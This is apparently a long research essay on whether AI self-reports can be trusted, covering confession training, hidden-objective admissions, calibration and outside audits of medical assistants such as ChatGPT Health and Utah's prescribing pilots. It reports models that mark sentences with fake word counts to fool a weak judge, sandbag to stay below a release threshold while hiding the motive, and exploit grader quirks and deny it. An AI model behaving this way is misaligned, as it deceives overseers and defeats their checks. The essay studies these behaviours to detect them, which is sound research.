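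In another experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions. One task was to write a letter from a chef trying a new sport, with sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model being trained learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the judge caught fewer of these failures, but the confessions improved until the model admitted to nearly every failure. For the chef's letter, it confessed that it had labelled its sentences with word counts but that the first didn't appear to have 12 words.

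This supports the argument about checking, because a judge that overlooks a wrong count can still confirm a wrong count that the model reports. But the researchers didn't repeat the training without the confession reward, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from that reward.

OpenAI attributes almost all the missing confessions to ambiguous instructions or the model's failure to recognise its mistake. Rewarding honesty does little to prevent such errors. A health assistant that overlooked one drug on a patient's list would sincerely report that it had checked the whole list.

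Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a later, somewhat improved round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say it had broken an instruction and less likely to say only that it was unsure. The exception was a test of *sandbagging*, which means doing badly on purpose. The model had learned that its developer would not release it if it scored above 50%. In most of the cases counted as failures to confess, it admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the threshold. The developer would most need to know the motive, because wrong answers alone look like a lack of ability.

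A confession also covers only the questions on the form. In many of Barak and colleagues' tests, a monitor that read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, outperformed one that read its confession, though in some tests confessions helped. But confessions also work for models that answer without writing out any reasoning.

### More honest or more thorough?

Sam Marks, who studies honesty in language models at Anthropic, argued that confession training had probably made the reports more thorough without making them more honest. The model already confessed fairly well before this training, and nothing in its training tasks clearly rewarded it for lying about its conduct afterwards. Wu confirmed that the researchers had found no deliberate omissions in those earlier confessions, so there may have been no dishonesty for the training to correct.

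Marks had first suspected that the model was merely learning the judge's preferences, but he withdrew that explanation after Wu and Boaz Barak replied that the tests used a different judge, which asked about one specific kind of misconduct. Wu and Barak accepted that they hadn't chosen the tests to provoke false confessions, but they thought honesty might have improved as well. Wu pointed to the experiment with the weak judge, where the cheating had emerged without anyone planning it. He also argued that trying harder to find the truth is, for most purposes, close to being more honest.

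Wu's last point is reasonable for a developer who wants a useful report. The difference matters when a model has something to gain by concealing information, because thoroughness can make an unbiased report more informative but doesn't reduce existing bias. The evidence fits Marks's explanation better, since the untrained model had so little dishonesty to remove. A stronger test would start with a model that lies about what it has done.

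### Practising admissions on school questions

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) first gave GPT-4.1 an ordinary task together with a secret objective and told it to keep the objective confidential. For example, as a tutor it had to get a suspicious link to the user, and as a travel assistant it had to book only American Airlines flights, although these cost far more. When they later asked the model whether it had a hidden objective, it always denied having one.

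They then trained GPT-4.1 on 385 school-level questions. Each appeared twice, once with a correct answer and once with a false one, which gave 770 short dialogues. In every dialogue the user asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. None of the examples mentioned secret objectives.

After this training, the model admitted to nearly all its hidden objectives when asked directly. The *F1 score*, which combines the share of hidden objectives detected with the share of admissions that were true, rose from 0 to 0.98. When the model had no hidden objective, it claimed to have one at most 1% of the time. Under further questioning, it revealed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task, compared with none before the training. In three of the four tasks, this still worked when the researchers gave the model an innocent cover story.

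Most of the effect disappeared when the model learned only the admissions and the false answers were just text it read. For the full effect, it had to learn to give the false answers itself before taking them back.

In another variation, Li and colleagues used hard questions to which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer. Training it to call those answers false did little to make it honest on other tasks, even though the admissions were correct. Training it to call them true, as it apparently believed, worked much better. This fits the distinction that Ren and colleagues draw between lies and inaccuracies. Honesty carried over to new tasks when the model was trained to give reports that matched its apparent beliefs, even though those beliefs were wrong.

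The training also made the model less likely to follow the developer's instructions when they conflicted with the user's. It did so 61% of the time, down from 72%. Because the developer's instructions also told it to keep the objective secret, some of its new candour may have been disobedience, though Li and colleagues doubt that this was the main cause. The training didn't make the model less likely to carry out its hidden objectives.

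Chaurasia, Tan and Li found a larger drop in accuracy. On factual questions that GPT-4.1 normally gets right, the model trained with the original method was wrong 43% of the time, compared with 9% for the untrained model. Replacing the invented errors with mistakes that GPT-4.1 makes anyway reduced the error rate to 11%, but the honesty carried over much less well. For example, they told models to argue for a given answer and conceal any mistake, and then asked whether the answer was true. A model trained on invented errors said the answer was false 48 percentage points more often when it was wrong than when it was right, compared with 5 points for the model trained on its own mistakes.

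No patient should get advice from a model that gets 43% of the questions it used to answer correctly wrong. A developer could instead keep the trained model as a separate copy for questioning. Li and colleagues tested this by giving such a copy the records of the ordinary model's work and asking about them as if the work were the copy's own. The copy detected slightly fewer hidden objectives, recovered considerably fewer details and coped less well with cover stories.

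These objectives were also in the prompt, where the model could read them. An assistant's tendency to tell patients what they hope to hear comes from its training, and the assistant may be unable to describe it.

### Whether a separate channel helps

Wang and colleagues at Anthropic published a related study in November 2025. According to Marks, whose group ran the study, training models to admit deception raised the average share of honest answers from 27% to 52% across five tests unlike the training examples. Three of the tests used models that researchers had trained to lie.

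The group also tried to create an honest-only channel, a marked block of text in which training only encouraged honesty. They gave the block a distinctive style and trained the assistant to answer questions truthfully there while lying in its ordinary answers to the same questions. None of this worked better than making the assistant more honest in general and then asking it to use the block. When the assistant lied about something, it tended to repeat the lie in the block.

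A stricter separation worked better. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of extra weights that a developer switches on only after the model has answered, so the training can't change the answers. They tested this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned to exploit invented quirks of its grader, such as a liking for population figures in brackets, and to deny doing so. On its own, the model never admitted to exploiting them. With the extra weights switched on, it flagged 96.6% of the affected answers and wrongly flagged 4.7% of the others. An ordinary Llama that read the same answers caught 46.1%. The 96.6% is the best result from several versions of the training and prompt, so a developer who had to choose one in advance might do worse.

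*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compares two ways of training a model to report on its own conduct. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B on questions about what the assistant had done or would do, and checked the replies against its actual behaviour. In one version, the assistant answered about itself. In the other, the same model took on a new role, the *observer*, and described the assistant in the third person. The tests covered flattery, false answers under pressure, cheating on coding tasks and similar conduct. Scores are given as *AUROC*, the chance that a random case of misconduct is rated more suspicious than a random innocent case, so guessing scores 0.5.

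| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |
| Having a more capable outside model read the conversation | 0.828 |
| Training the assistant with Wang and colleagues' general honesty method | 0.864 |
| Training the assistant on questions with checked answers | 0.877 |
| Training the observer on questions with checked answers | 0.907 |

The last row is 0.131 higher than the first, and training on questions whose answers developers can check gives the assistant 0.101 of that without any new role. A separate channel therefore seems to help, but less than this training does. The test of cheating on coding tasks had only 40 cases, so small differences may be due to chance.

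The researchers advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because this could teach the assistant to evade the observer. The same risk applies to confessions. If a developer used them to decide which answers to penalize, admissions would again lead to penalties, which would bring back the bias that the separate reward was meant to remove.

It is unclear how widely any such training carries over. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies by open models. On unfamiliar kinds of lie, these detectors barely beat models that had only been given a prompt. Cooney, Africa and Irving add that many models trained to lie for such experiments may not believe the opposite of what they say. If so, a detector may miss these "lies" because there is no lie to detect, or flag them because it is responding to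 something else.

### Measuring confidence with ten answers

For a patient deciding whether to take an assistant's advice, an estimate of how likely the advice is to be right is often more useful than a confession about what the model did. *Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

Suppose an assistant answers ten questions. It says it is "90% sure" of five answers, and four of them (80%) are right. It says it is "60% sure" of the other five, and two of them (40%) are right. The gaps between stated confidence and accuracy are 10 and 20 percentage points. The *expected calibration error* is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group, which here is 15 points, or 0.15.

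An assistant can reduce this error to zero without helping the patient tell right answers from wrong ones. If it said "60% sure" all ten times and was right six times, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the patient couldn't tell which six answers to trust. The *Brier score* penalizes both this failure and poor calibration. It counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and averages the squared difference between that number and the stated probability, so lower scores are better.

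| Stated confidence in the ten answers | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for five (four right), 60% for five (two right) | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 60% for all ten (six right) | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 80% for five (four right), 40% for five (two right) | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |

AUROC is the chance that a random right answer comes with more confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. The third row describes the first assistant after someone corrects its exaggerated confidence figures. The second row's Brier score, 0.24, equals *p*(1 − *p*) for an accuracy of 60%, which is the patient's uncertainty before hearing any confidence figures. The corrected figures remove 17% of that uncertainty, compared with only 6% for the original figures if the patient takes them literally.

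### Stated confidence on medical questions

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 1,965 multiple-choice questions, comprising 655 licensing-exam questions and two rewordings of each. The models' stated confidence averaged 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong.

Some models were underconfident. GPT-4o was right 74% of the time with an average stated confidence of 63%, and four of the five most accurate models understated their accuracy. GPT-3.5 was overconfident, with 49% accuracy and 82% average confidence. Qwen2-72B's average confidence of 57.7% almost exactly matched its accuracy of 57.8%, but its confidence was only two percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

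GPT-4o had the largest gap, at 5.4 points. But its stated confidence varied so widely within each group that a straight-line prediction from it would remove only about 2% of the uncertainty about whether an answer was right, hardly better than the 1% for psychiatric patients' estimates of their own reliability in the study by Šilhán and colleagues.

Newer models seem better calibrated. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, tested six models on 2,000 exam questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. Each model answered a question and then, in reply to a second prompt, rated its certainty from 0 to 100.

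| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

The researchers calculated this error separately for each specialty, so some of it is due to chance. Even a perfectly calibrated model with 90% accuracy would have an average error of about 0.024 on 100 questions. The differences between specialties were larger than this. The mean error was 0.041 for skin conditions and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident.

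Boie and colleagues interpret an error of 0.10 as at least one confidently wrong answer in ten. This holds only if all the error comes from overconfidence, since a model that gives 80% confidence and is right 90% of the time has the same calibration error. The low figures at the top of the table also don't prove that patients could use the ratings to pick out bad answers, because a model with 90% accuracy that gave every answer a 90% rating would have a calibration error of zero.

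Exam questions also have a short list of possible answers, while patients usually get explanations in prose. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* finds that when models explained radiology to patients, their confidence had almost no relation to their accuracy, with a correlation of at most 0.124. The models presented 88.4% of their worst errors with high confidence. The share was 61.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 100% for Grok. These are older models, and few studies allow a comparison, because only a minority of the studies reviewed in *Large language models in healthcare* report calibration.

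### Measuring confidence without asking for it

A developer can also use the probability that the model assigns to each possible answer instead of its stated confidence. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, these probabilities had better Brier scores than stated confidence for every model tested. The improvement for GPT-4o was small, from 0.10 to 0.09.

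Such probabilities can also be far too high. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), a Qwen model assigned more than 99% to its answer on 68.9% of the English questions, but only 65.6% of those answers were right. The researchers removed most of the calibration error by rescaling all of a model's probabilities with a single number. For another model, Jais, this left nearly every answer with about the same confidence. Its AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.60, so its probabilities barely helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, even though they were well calibrated.

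Asking an assistant the same question several times can help show how reliable its answer is. If it names the same diagnosis in nine runs out of ten, that diagnosis is probably more reliable than if it names five different ones. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* tests this on 551 cases. Agreement between runs separated right diagnoses from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.747 for the model's own probabilities. An earlier study cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research* found a lower range of 0.68 to 0.79.

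Agreement between runs measures a model's behaviour, so in this respect it is more like a watch's step count than a patient's report. But repeating a measurement doesn't remove systematic error, whether it comes from a watch or a model. If a model makes the same mistake every time, the confidence calculated from its answers will be high. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* tested models on problems where they did badly, and found that confidence calculated from repeated answers was still too high for o1 and for leading Gemini and DeepSeek models. Ten runs also cost about ten times as much as one.

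### Scoring rules

Developers can also train a model to state its confidence accurately by using the Brier score as a penalty. The Brier score is a *scoring rule*, a formula that scores a stated probability against the outcome. The table shows the expected penalty for an answer with a 70% chance of being right, under the Brier rule and under a rule that uses the plain difference between the stated probability and the outcome.

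| Stated confidence | Squared difference (Brier) | Plain difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A model gets the lowest expected penalty under the Brier rule by reporting its true confidence. Under the other rule, it does best by claiming certainty about any answer that is more likely right than wrong, so training with a badly chosen rule can make a model overconfident.

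If the true probability is *t* and the model's reported probability is *r*, the expected Brier penalty is *t*(1 − *t*) + (*r* − *t*)². Only the second term depends on the report, and it has the same form as the lying cost in Kartik's model, so a report scored this way is no longer cheap talk.

However, a model trained on the Brier penalty alone could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Developers therefore have to reward correct answers as well.

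Training of this kind has worked on medical images. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) reports training two models, MedGemma and Qwen2-VL, with a penalty based partly on the Brier score. Averaged across three question sets, the method had the best calibration error, Brier score and AUROC of those compared. The training did more than rescale the confidence figures, because AUROC improved and rescaling alone leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. The researchers also altered images and text during training to expose which evidence the models were using, so the Brier penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

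Training models on examples of uncertain diagnoses can also help them recognise uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, the best model without this training recognised uncertain diagnoses with an accuracy of only 0.057. Trained models reached 0.594 to 0.658, though they still missed many uncertain cases.

### What the developer must be able to check

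Each method depends on a different kind of check, and some of these are much easier than others for a health assistant.

| Method | What the developer must be able to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confession | The evidence for an admitted fault | A log confirms that the assistant opened only four of seven files |
| Training on admitted mistakes | Whether the model believes its practice answers | It gives the same answer to a drug question in ten separate runs |
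| Observer | What the assistant does when run again | It drops a correct warning once the patient objects |
| Repeated answers | Whether the answers agree | Nine of ten runs name the same diagnosis |
| Scoring rule | Whether the answer was right | A pharmacist confirms the dose |

OpenAI emphasizes that confession training doesn't need a definitive record of whether the model complied. If the developer had such a record, it could penalize the fault directly. A scoring rule, by contrast, requires someone to establish the right answer, which is simple for exam questions but expensive for real conversations. A developer might therefore have a pharmacist check only a random sample of conversations.

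How well checking a sample of answers works depends on what else affects the reward for the model's stated confidence. Suppose users like confident answers, so that each extra percentage point of stated confidence adds 0.0005 points of reward. If the full Brier penalty applies to every answer, the model maximizes its reward by overstating its confidence by 2.5 percentage points. If the developer checks only one answer in ten, the expected penalty falls to a tenth and the best overstatement grows to 25 points. If users' approval has no effect on the reward for stated confidence, the model does best by reporting its confidence accurately however rarely the developer checks, although it may need more training to learn this. Separating this reward from users' approval, as confession training does, therefore makes a small number of checks much more effective.

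A patient who asks whether a new tablet is causing their tiredness may never find out, so a developer can't score the assistant's "80% sure". The developer can train the assistant only on questions with known answers. Boie and colleagues' results differed threefold between specialties, which is a reason to doubt that good calibration on some medical questions extends to others.

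## AI health assistants in use: stated performance and outside checks

Patients already ask assistants many questions whose answers nobody will score. Most of what they can learn about the reliability of those answers comes from the company that made the assistant. The company receives the model's test results and self-reports, and when it passes some of them on to patients, doctors and regulators, it becomes a sender with sales at stake.

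### What the makers say

Health in ChatGPT explains and advises, and two smaller services in Utah also prescribe. Doctronic renews prescriptions for $4 each, and Nolla Health's app, Nolla Derm, prescribes acne treatments from $4.99 a month. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) report what the two companies have said about their accuracy.

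| Assistant | What it receives | What its maker states |
|---|---|---|
| Health in ChatGPT | Typed questions and, with permission, Apple Health data and medical records | Newer models beat an older one on a health benchmark, but can still make mistakes |
| Doctronic | The patient's answers to a few questions and a record of medicines that pharmacies have dispensed | 97% agreement with doctors, no adverse events |
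| Nolla Derm | A questionnaire and photographs of the face | Clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations |

OpenAI warns that connected data may be incomplete or out of date, and asks users to correct it. They can remove conditions and medicines that no longer apply and add missing details. These edits should make the record more accurate, but they also bring part of a hospital's record closer to the patient's own report. If the assistant receives only the edited list, it can't tell whether a patient deleted an outdated diagnosis or an embarrassing one.

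OpenAI also reports that physicians tested the product extensively before release, and that every GPT-5.6 model outperformed GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, a set of difficult health tasks. The launch post ranks the models but gives no error rates. Chakraborty and Harbaugh showed that a biased sender can rank things credibly, but only if it gains equally from either order. OpenAI gains more if GPT-5.6 ranks higher, because only paying users get GPT-5.6 Sol, which it calls its strongest model yet for health. Still, anyone with the test questions and access to both models could check the claim, so it isn't pure cheap talk.

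The warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes is true, but it applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help a patient pick out the wrong ones.

### Microsoft's diagnostic study

Microsoft has published more detailed evidence about its diagnostic system MAI-DxO. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, reported that the system correctly diagnosed up to 85% of cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians. The Stack, in *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, noted that the comparison used 304 cases and 21 doctors, and asked whether a system that finds rare diseases would also recognise common ones.

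Microsoft has an interest in this result, but a test on published cases gives outsiders more to examine than a marketing claim does. The bigger limitation is that the system worked from case records rather than from patients with something to gain or hide. The study therefore tests the system only where the sender has no bias.

Results for MAI-DxO may not carry over to Copilot Health, Microsoft's health assistant for consumers. Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* cites hundreds of clinicians and external reviewers and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in support of its health work. That standard covers how a company manages its AI systems, so the certificate is not evidence of how often the advice is right.

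### An outside test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched an earlier version of its product, ChatGPT Health, in January 2026. The first independent safety evaluation came out in Nature Medicine on 23 February, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues presented 60 clinician-written patient stories, covering 21 areas of medicine, in 16 variations each, which gave 960 responses. Three physicians had independently judged how urgent each case was. The assistant had to choose between staying at home, a routine appointment within a few weeks, an urgent one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency room now, according to *New study shows ChatGPT Health failed to identify medical emergencies* by youcanknowthings.

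ChatGPT Health did well on the two middle levels of urgency, but it recommended too much urgency in 65% of the non-urgent cases and too little in 52% of the emergencies. According to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), it recognised classic emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis, but underestimated diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood) and emerging respiratory failure.

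In TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*, the medical informatics researcher Isaac Kohane says language models are least safe at such clinical extremes. The scale itself creates part of the pattern, because an assistant that misjudges an emergency can only underestimate it, and one that misjudges a case needing no care can only overestimate it. The 960 responses come from only 60 stories, so a few difficult emergencies may account for much of the 52%.

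If the figure held for real patients, the assistant's reassurance would be worth little. Suppose 5 of every 100 people who describe new symptoms have an emergency, and the assistant sends 48% of the emergencies to the emergency room and nobody else. Someone it doesn't send still has a 2.7% chance of having an emergency, or about one in 37.

When a story played down the symptoms, the odds of a less urgent recommendation rose by a factor of 11.7, which would raise a 10% chance of such a recommendation to 57%. A doctor who expects patients to understate their symptoms would instead adjust toward more urgent care.

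Some of the wrong advice came with a correct explanation. Digital Health Insights describes a case in which ChatGPT Health identified the danger of early respiratory failure in its written analysis but advised waiting. A patient who read only the recommendation would have missed the danger. A second program could look for such contradictions between analysis and advice without being given the correct diagnosis.

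The study also covered suicide alerts. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) reports that the alerts sometimes appeared in lower-risk cases and failed to appear in higher-risk ones. Users who know the alerts exist may take their absence as a sign that the situation isn't serious.

The product has changed since February. OpenAI said in its July launch post that GPT-5.5 Instant, the model for free users, is meaningfully better at recognising when urgent care may be needed. That is the weakness the study found, but the post gives no miss rate to compare with the 52%. Repeating the 60 stories on the current product would provide one with little work. The test should include ordinary conversations, because people with access to ChatGPT Health had more than 70% of their health conversations outside it. A further test would need real patients, who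 often leave out details that a clinician would include.

There is less evidence on how well assistants interpret wearable data. MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Apple Health Integration Flaws Exposed in New Report* (2026) recounts how a Washington Post reporter gave ChatGPT ten years of Apple Watch data and got discouraging results. One person's data can reveal a fault but not how common it is. Researchers could give an assistant watch and laboratory sleep records from the same nights and check whether its advice differs.

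### Doctors checking prescriptions in Utah

Utah relaxes some of its rules so that companies can test AI on real patients. In October 2026 it let Nolla Derm issue first prescriptions for acne, with what Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes as three stages of physician review. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's plan:

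1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the assistant prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the assistant has passed to a clinician.

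ASCO AI in Oncology instead describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

The pilot also limits the damage that a misleading report could do. The assistant can choose only from pre-approved treatments, and it doesn't prescribe tablets or treat severe acne. Patients have little to gain by exaggerating to get an acne cream, and the photographs would often contradict them. Doctronic's list of about 190 medicines similarly excludes controlled substances because patients have most reason to lie to get them.

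Doctronic started in January, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* covers its first five months. The assistant recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of these recommendations. It referred the other 28% to a physician, who judged the referral appropriate 69% of the time and overcautious the rest.

Referring a request to a physician is a kind of self-report, because it signals that the assistant shouldn't decide the case alone. The physicians judged that about 26 of every 100 requests needed more than a routine renewal, and the assistant referred 19 of those. On the measure used for the tick box, its decisions removed about 38% of the uncertainty about which requests needed more than a routine renewal, compared with about 2% for GPT-4o's stated confidence on exam questions. The tasks are very different,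 though, and if the physicians saw the assistant's recommendation before deciding, some of the agreement may be deference.

The 97% that Doctronic has quoted publicly uses a looser standard than the 91%. It counts renewals that at least one of two physicians approved, but the second physician reviewed only cases in which the first wanted more information. If two physicians each questioned 9% of renewals at random, at least one would approve 99% of them, while both would approve only 83%. In practice, the second physicians sided with the assistant in about two-thirds of the disputed cases, well below 91%, which suggests that the first physicians had often noticed a real problem.

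It is also unclear which requests these percentages represent. Nonalgorithmic cites data from the Utah Investigative Journalism Project showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests between January and September. If most of the difficult requests were among those it did not complete, agreement on the completed ones would overstate how well the assistant handles requests overall.

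### How much 100 checks can show

If a share *e* of decisions is wrong and errors are independent, the probability of finding at least one error in *n* checks is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 2% and 100 checks, the probability is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

| True rate of wrong decisions | Chance that 100 checks find one | Chance that 500 checks find one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | Almost 100% |
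| 2% | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

These figures assume that the physician notices every error. If physicians notice only seven in ten, the 87% falls to 76%.

If 100 checks of an AI health assistant found no errors, its error rate could still be near 3%, because an assistant with that rate would pass 100 checks without an error about one time in 20. In general, the highest plausible error rate after a clean result is about 3 divided by the number of checks. That is 0.6% for 500 checks and 0.1% for 3,000.

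Nolla's target of 95% agreement is also an imprecise test with a sample this small. If the state applies it to the first 100 patients, with one decision each, an assistant whose decisions physicians would reject 8% of the time in the long run has an 18% chance of meeting the target. There is also a 21% chance that an assistant with a long-run rejection rate of 4% would miss it.

Errors may also cluster. Suppose one treatment accounts for 5% of prescriptions, and the assistant gets a fifth of those wrong but makes no other mistakes. Its overall error rate is 1%, and a random check of 100 prescriptions across all treatments has a 37% chance of finding no errors. If physicians checked 100 prescriptions for that treatment alone, they would expect to find 20 errors. Doctronic's pilot takes this approach. Physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any prescription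 goes out.

After the first two stages, which take at least 12 weeks, physicians review only a 10% sample of prescriptions. If Nolla Derm issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and one of them was dangerous, that month's sample would have a 10% chance of including it. Over the remaining nine months or so of the one-year pilot, the samples would have roughly a 61% chance of including at least one of the nine dangerous prescriptions. Physicians must also review every side effect, which could catch more, but only if patients notice side effects and report them.

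### Who checks, and who reports

Doctronic's own physicians reviewed its renewals, and Nolla's chief medical adviser is on the team of physicians overseeing its pilot. These reviewers may well be scrupulous, but their agreement with the assistant is also a report from a party with something to gain, because agreement moves the company towards a stage with less review.

Utah depends heavily on the companies' own reports. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the head of the state's AI office describes monthly reports from Nolla that cover things like the number of patients served and any outcomes the company has observed. In an update to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page about three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious incident,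 though one could have gone unreported. The office has since begun an independent review of Doctronic, and its agreement with Nolla provides for state-vetted outside auditors.

Reviews also tend to reveal excessive caution more easily than insufficient caution. A physician sees every request the assistant passes on, so physicians quickly notice the unnecessary ones. Once the assistant works alone, reviewers will find a renewal that should have gone to a physician only if they sample it or somebody complains. A Doctronic founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. If the company responds mainly to the errors it sees, the assistant will gradually become less careful. The state seems aware of this risk. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* quotes the state's view that overcaution in a new system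 is "appropriate and welcome".

### Claims that these audits leave untested

| Claim, stated or implied | Do the reviews test it? |
|---|---|
| "This treatment is suitable, given what the patient entered" | Yes, in every case they cover |
| "This case needs a doctor" | Yes |
| "This case doesn't need a doctor" | Only in the cases they cover |
| "The patient's information is complete" | Mostly not |
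| "Serious harm is very rare" | Only with thousands of cases and reliable follow-up |
| "You can safely wait until Monday", in a chatbot's reply | No |

The fourth row matters most for renewals. Doctronic's reviewers used the information the assistant had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate, so if the patient left out a fact, the assistant and the reviewer could both be misled and still agree. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists facts that a pharmacy record doesn't reliably contain, such as declining kidney function, a recent pregnancy or a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, which matters for someone taking certain antidepressants. The American College of Physicians (ACP) points out that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a condition is getting worse.

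The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to connect their medical records or have a free video appointment, but not require either. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict rule might exclude the people whom the service could help most. The office also notes that many human prescribers renew medicines with little more information. This is a fair defence of the service, but it doesn't show that the 97% figure measures safety. Auditors could test whether the missing information matters by obtaining full records for a random sample of consenting patients and asking a physician who hasn't seen the assistant's decisions to decide independently.

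Liability can discourage false claims about harms too rare for an audit to find. The memorandum reports that Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. A company that pays almost nothing when its assistant is wrong can advertise high accuracy at little risk. The office proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's later contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm from the assistant's outputs. In Kartik's terms, this ban adds a lying cost. It deters false claims only if an injured patient can trace the harm to the prescription, which is easier for a severe rash than for gradual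 kidney failure.

General advice from a chatbot is even harder to trace. If ChatGPT tells someone with chest pain to rest, there is no prescription to sample, and OpenAI may never learn what happened next. More than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week, so if one in 10,000 received dangerous advice, more than 30,000 people would be affected weekly. A developer or outside researcher could ask a random sample of consenting users a week later what they did and how they are. People in hospital would be among the least likely to answer, so the researchers would also have to find out why some users didn't reply.

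## Which assumptions of the theory fail for learned systems

A company that sells an assistant fits Crawford and Sobel's model fairly well, because it knows more than its customers and gains when they believe it. The assistant fits less well when it reports on its own work. The model requires a sender that knows the state, has fixed preferences and picks whichever message serves them best. The receiver must know the sender's bias, and neither the receiver nor the act of reporting can change the sender. None of these six assumptions fully holds for an assistant built on a language model, but some of the failures make its reports easier to believe.

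### Knowing the state

A patient with a headache knows that it hurts, but an assistant that states "I checked your whole medication list" may have no more information about whether it did so than somebody reading the log. *Introspection* in a language model would mean reporting something about itself that an outsider couldn't work out from its visible output.

In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own answers to hypothetical questions, and trained a second model to predict the first model's answers from the same record of its behaviour. The first model predicted its answers better than the second did, which suggests that it drew on something the record didn't contain. It had this advantage on simple tasks but not on more complex ones. In 2025, Anthropic inserted the pattern of internal activity for a particular concept into its model Claude while it was running,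 then asked whether Claude noticed an unusual thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. It almost never claimed to notice one when the researchers had inserted nothing.

At these rates, a yes is strong evidence of an inserted concept, but a no is very weak evidence against one. If half the trials contain an inserted concept, the chance that a trial contains one is still 44% after a no.

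Models' explanations also often omit what influenced their answers. Dietz and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had swayed its answers only 25% of the time, and that rewarding it for correct answers raised this to 28% at most. A health assistant might similarly give a diagnosis because the patient suggested it, then list symptoms as its reasons.

In an experiment by Dietz and colleagues, a model exploited its grader's quirks and denied it, but extra weights exposed the exploitation. This shows that information can be present in a model without reaching its ordinary reports. Leaving every topic related to reward out of the training hardly changed the result. The extra weights still flagged 96.3% of the affected answers and 4.4% of the others, and some of the written reviews also named the invented quirk.

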